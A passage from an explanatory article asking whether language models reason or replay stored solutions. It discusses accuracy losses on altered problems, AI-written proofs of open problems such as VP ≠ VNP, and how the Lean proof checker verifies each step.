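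Tighidet and colleagues also replaced only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy fell as the share replaced rose towards half, then partly recovered as the text became wholly fictitious. Mixed texts seem to be harder because the altered text contradicts what the model learned about the real names still in it.

### What the size of a gap implies

One way to compare these results is to calculate the share of correct answers that an alteration costs:

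loss = 1 − (accuracy on altered problems / accuracy on familiar problems)

For GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort, the score falls from 94.25 to 89.90, a relative drop of about 5%. For the riddles, it falls from 84.9 to 50.7, a relative drop of about 40%, ranging from 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 65% for Claude Opus 4.6.

A loss of 5% means that the model rarely depends on knowing the people and dates in a text. The model could still be replaying a learned step pattern, because the same steps solve both versions. For example, a model that subtracts the earlier year from the later one whenever a question contains "how long" will do equally well with real and invented years.

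Because the lookalikes need a different method from the riddles, they can reveal when a model is following a learned recipe. The 40% loss on them is strong evidence that models often responded to the form of the question, especially since people found the lookalikes easier than the riddles. But a large loss has to be interpreted alongside the errors themselves. GPT-4o also lost about a third of its correct answers on the kiwi problems, and many of those errors may have come from reasonable readings of an unclear question.

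### Theorems without a stored proof

All these altered problems still resemble something in the training text. Open problems in mathematics are a better test of whether a model relies on stored solutions, because their solutions didn't exist when the model was trained.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, October 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). According to Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. The Xena Project (November 2026), which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that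 about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) described them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are

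determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

The determinant and the permanent of an n × n table are both sums of n! products, which is more than 10¹⁸ when n = 20. The determinant can be computed much faster, using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a power of n. The AI-written proofs show that, over ordinary numbers, the permanent has no such method.

A model couldn't have recalled these proofs, because nobody had written them. Some lesser-known problems on OpenAI's list might have had an overlooked solution in an old paper, but this is very unlikely for VP ≠ VNP, which specialists had worked on for more than four decades. These results are the strongest evidence against the idea that models can only reproduce stored solutions.

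### What a checked proof shows

Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with versions for Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The letter problem shows how this works. Let a be a proof of A, and let h₁, h₂ and h₃ stand for the rules "if A then B", "if B then C" and "if C then D". Each rule turns a proof of its condition into a proof of its conclusion, so the proof of D is

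h₃(h₂(h₁(a)))

If a model left out a step and wrote h₃(h₁(a)), Lean would reject it, because h₃ needs a proof of C and h₁(a) is a proof of B. Lean would also reject an unproved claim that C holds. An argument that Lean accepts is therefore a derivation, but people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the theorem they meant.

Lean checks the finished proof but not the private trace the model wrote while finding it. That trace could contain false starts, guesses and familiar arguments that didn't apply. A model that can run Lean while it works can also discard its mistakes. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and the model's guess at each step is right one time in ten. Without a checker, its chance of guessing the whole proof is 1 in 10⁵⁰. With a checker that tests each step before the model moves on, it needs about 500 guesses on average. Real proofs aren't this simple, but the example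 shows that a model whose guesses are usually wrong can still produce a valid proof if a checker reliably rejects the wrong ones.

The models may also have combined techniques that mathematicians already knew. The training experiments showed that even small models can join separately learned steps into new chains, and human mathematicians mostly build on known techniques too. A known technique works on a new problem only if its conditions hold there. In a checked proof those conditions hold, so the premises support the finished steps, wherever the model learned them.

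It is less clear what a model does when it fails. OpenAI's manuscripts cover 372 of about 4,000 problems. On the rest, the model may have recognised that it had no proof, or it may have written familiar arguments that the premises didn't support. Its traces on those problems would be better evidence of how often it replays learned steps than its successful proofs are.
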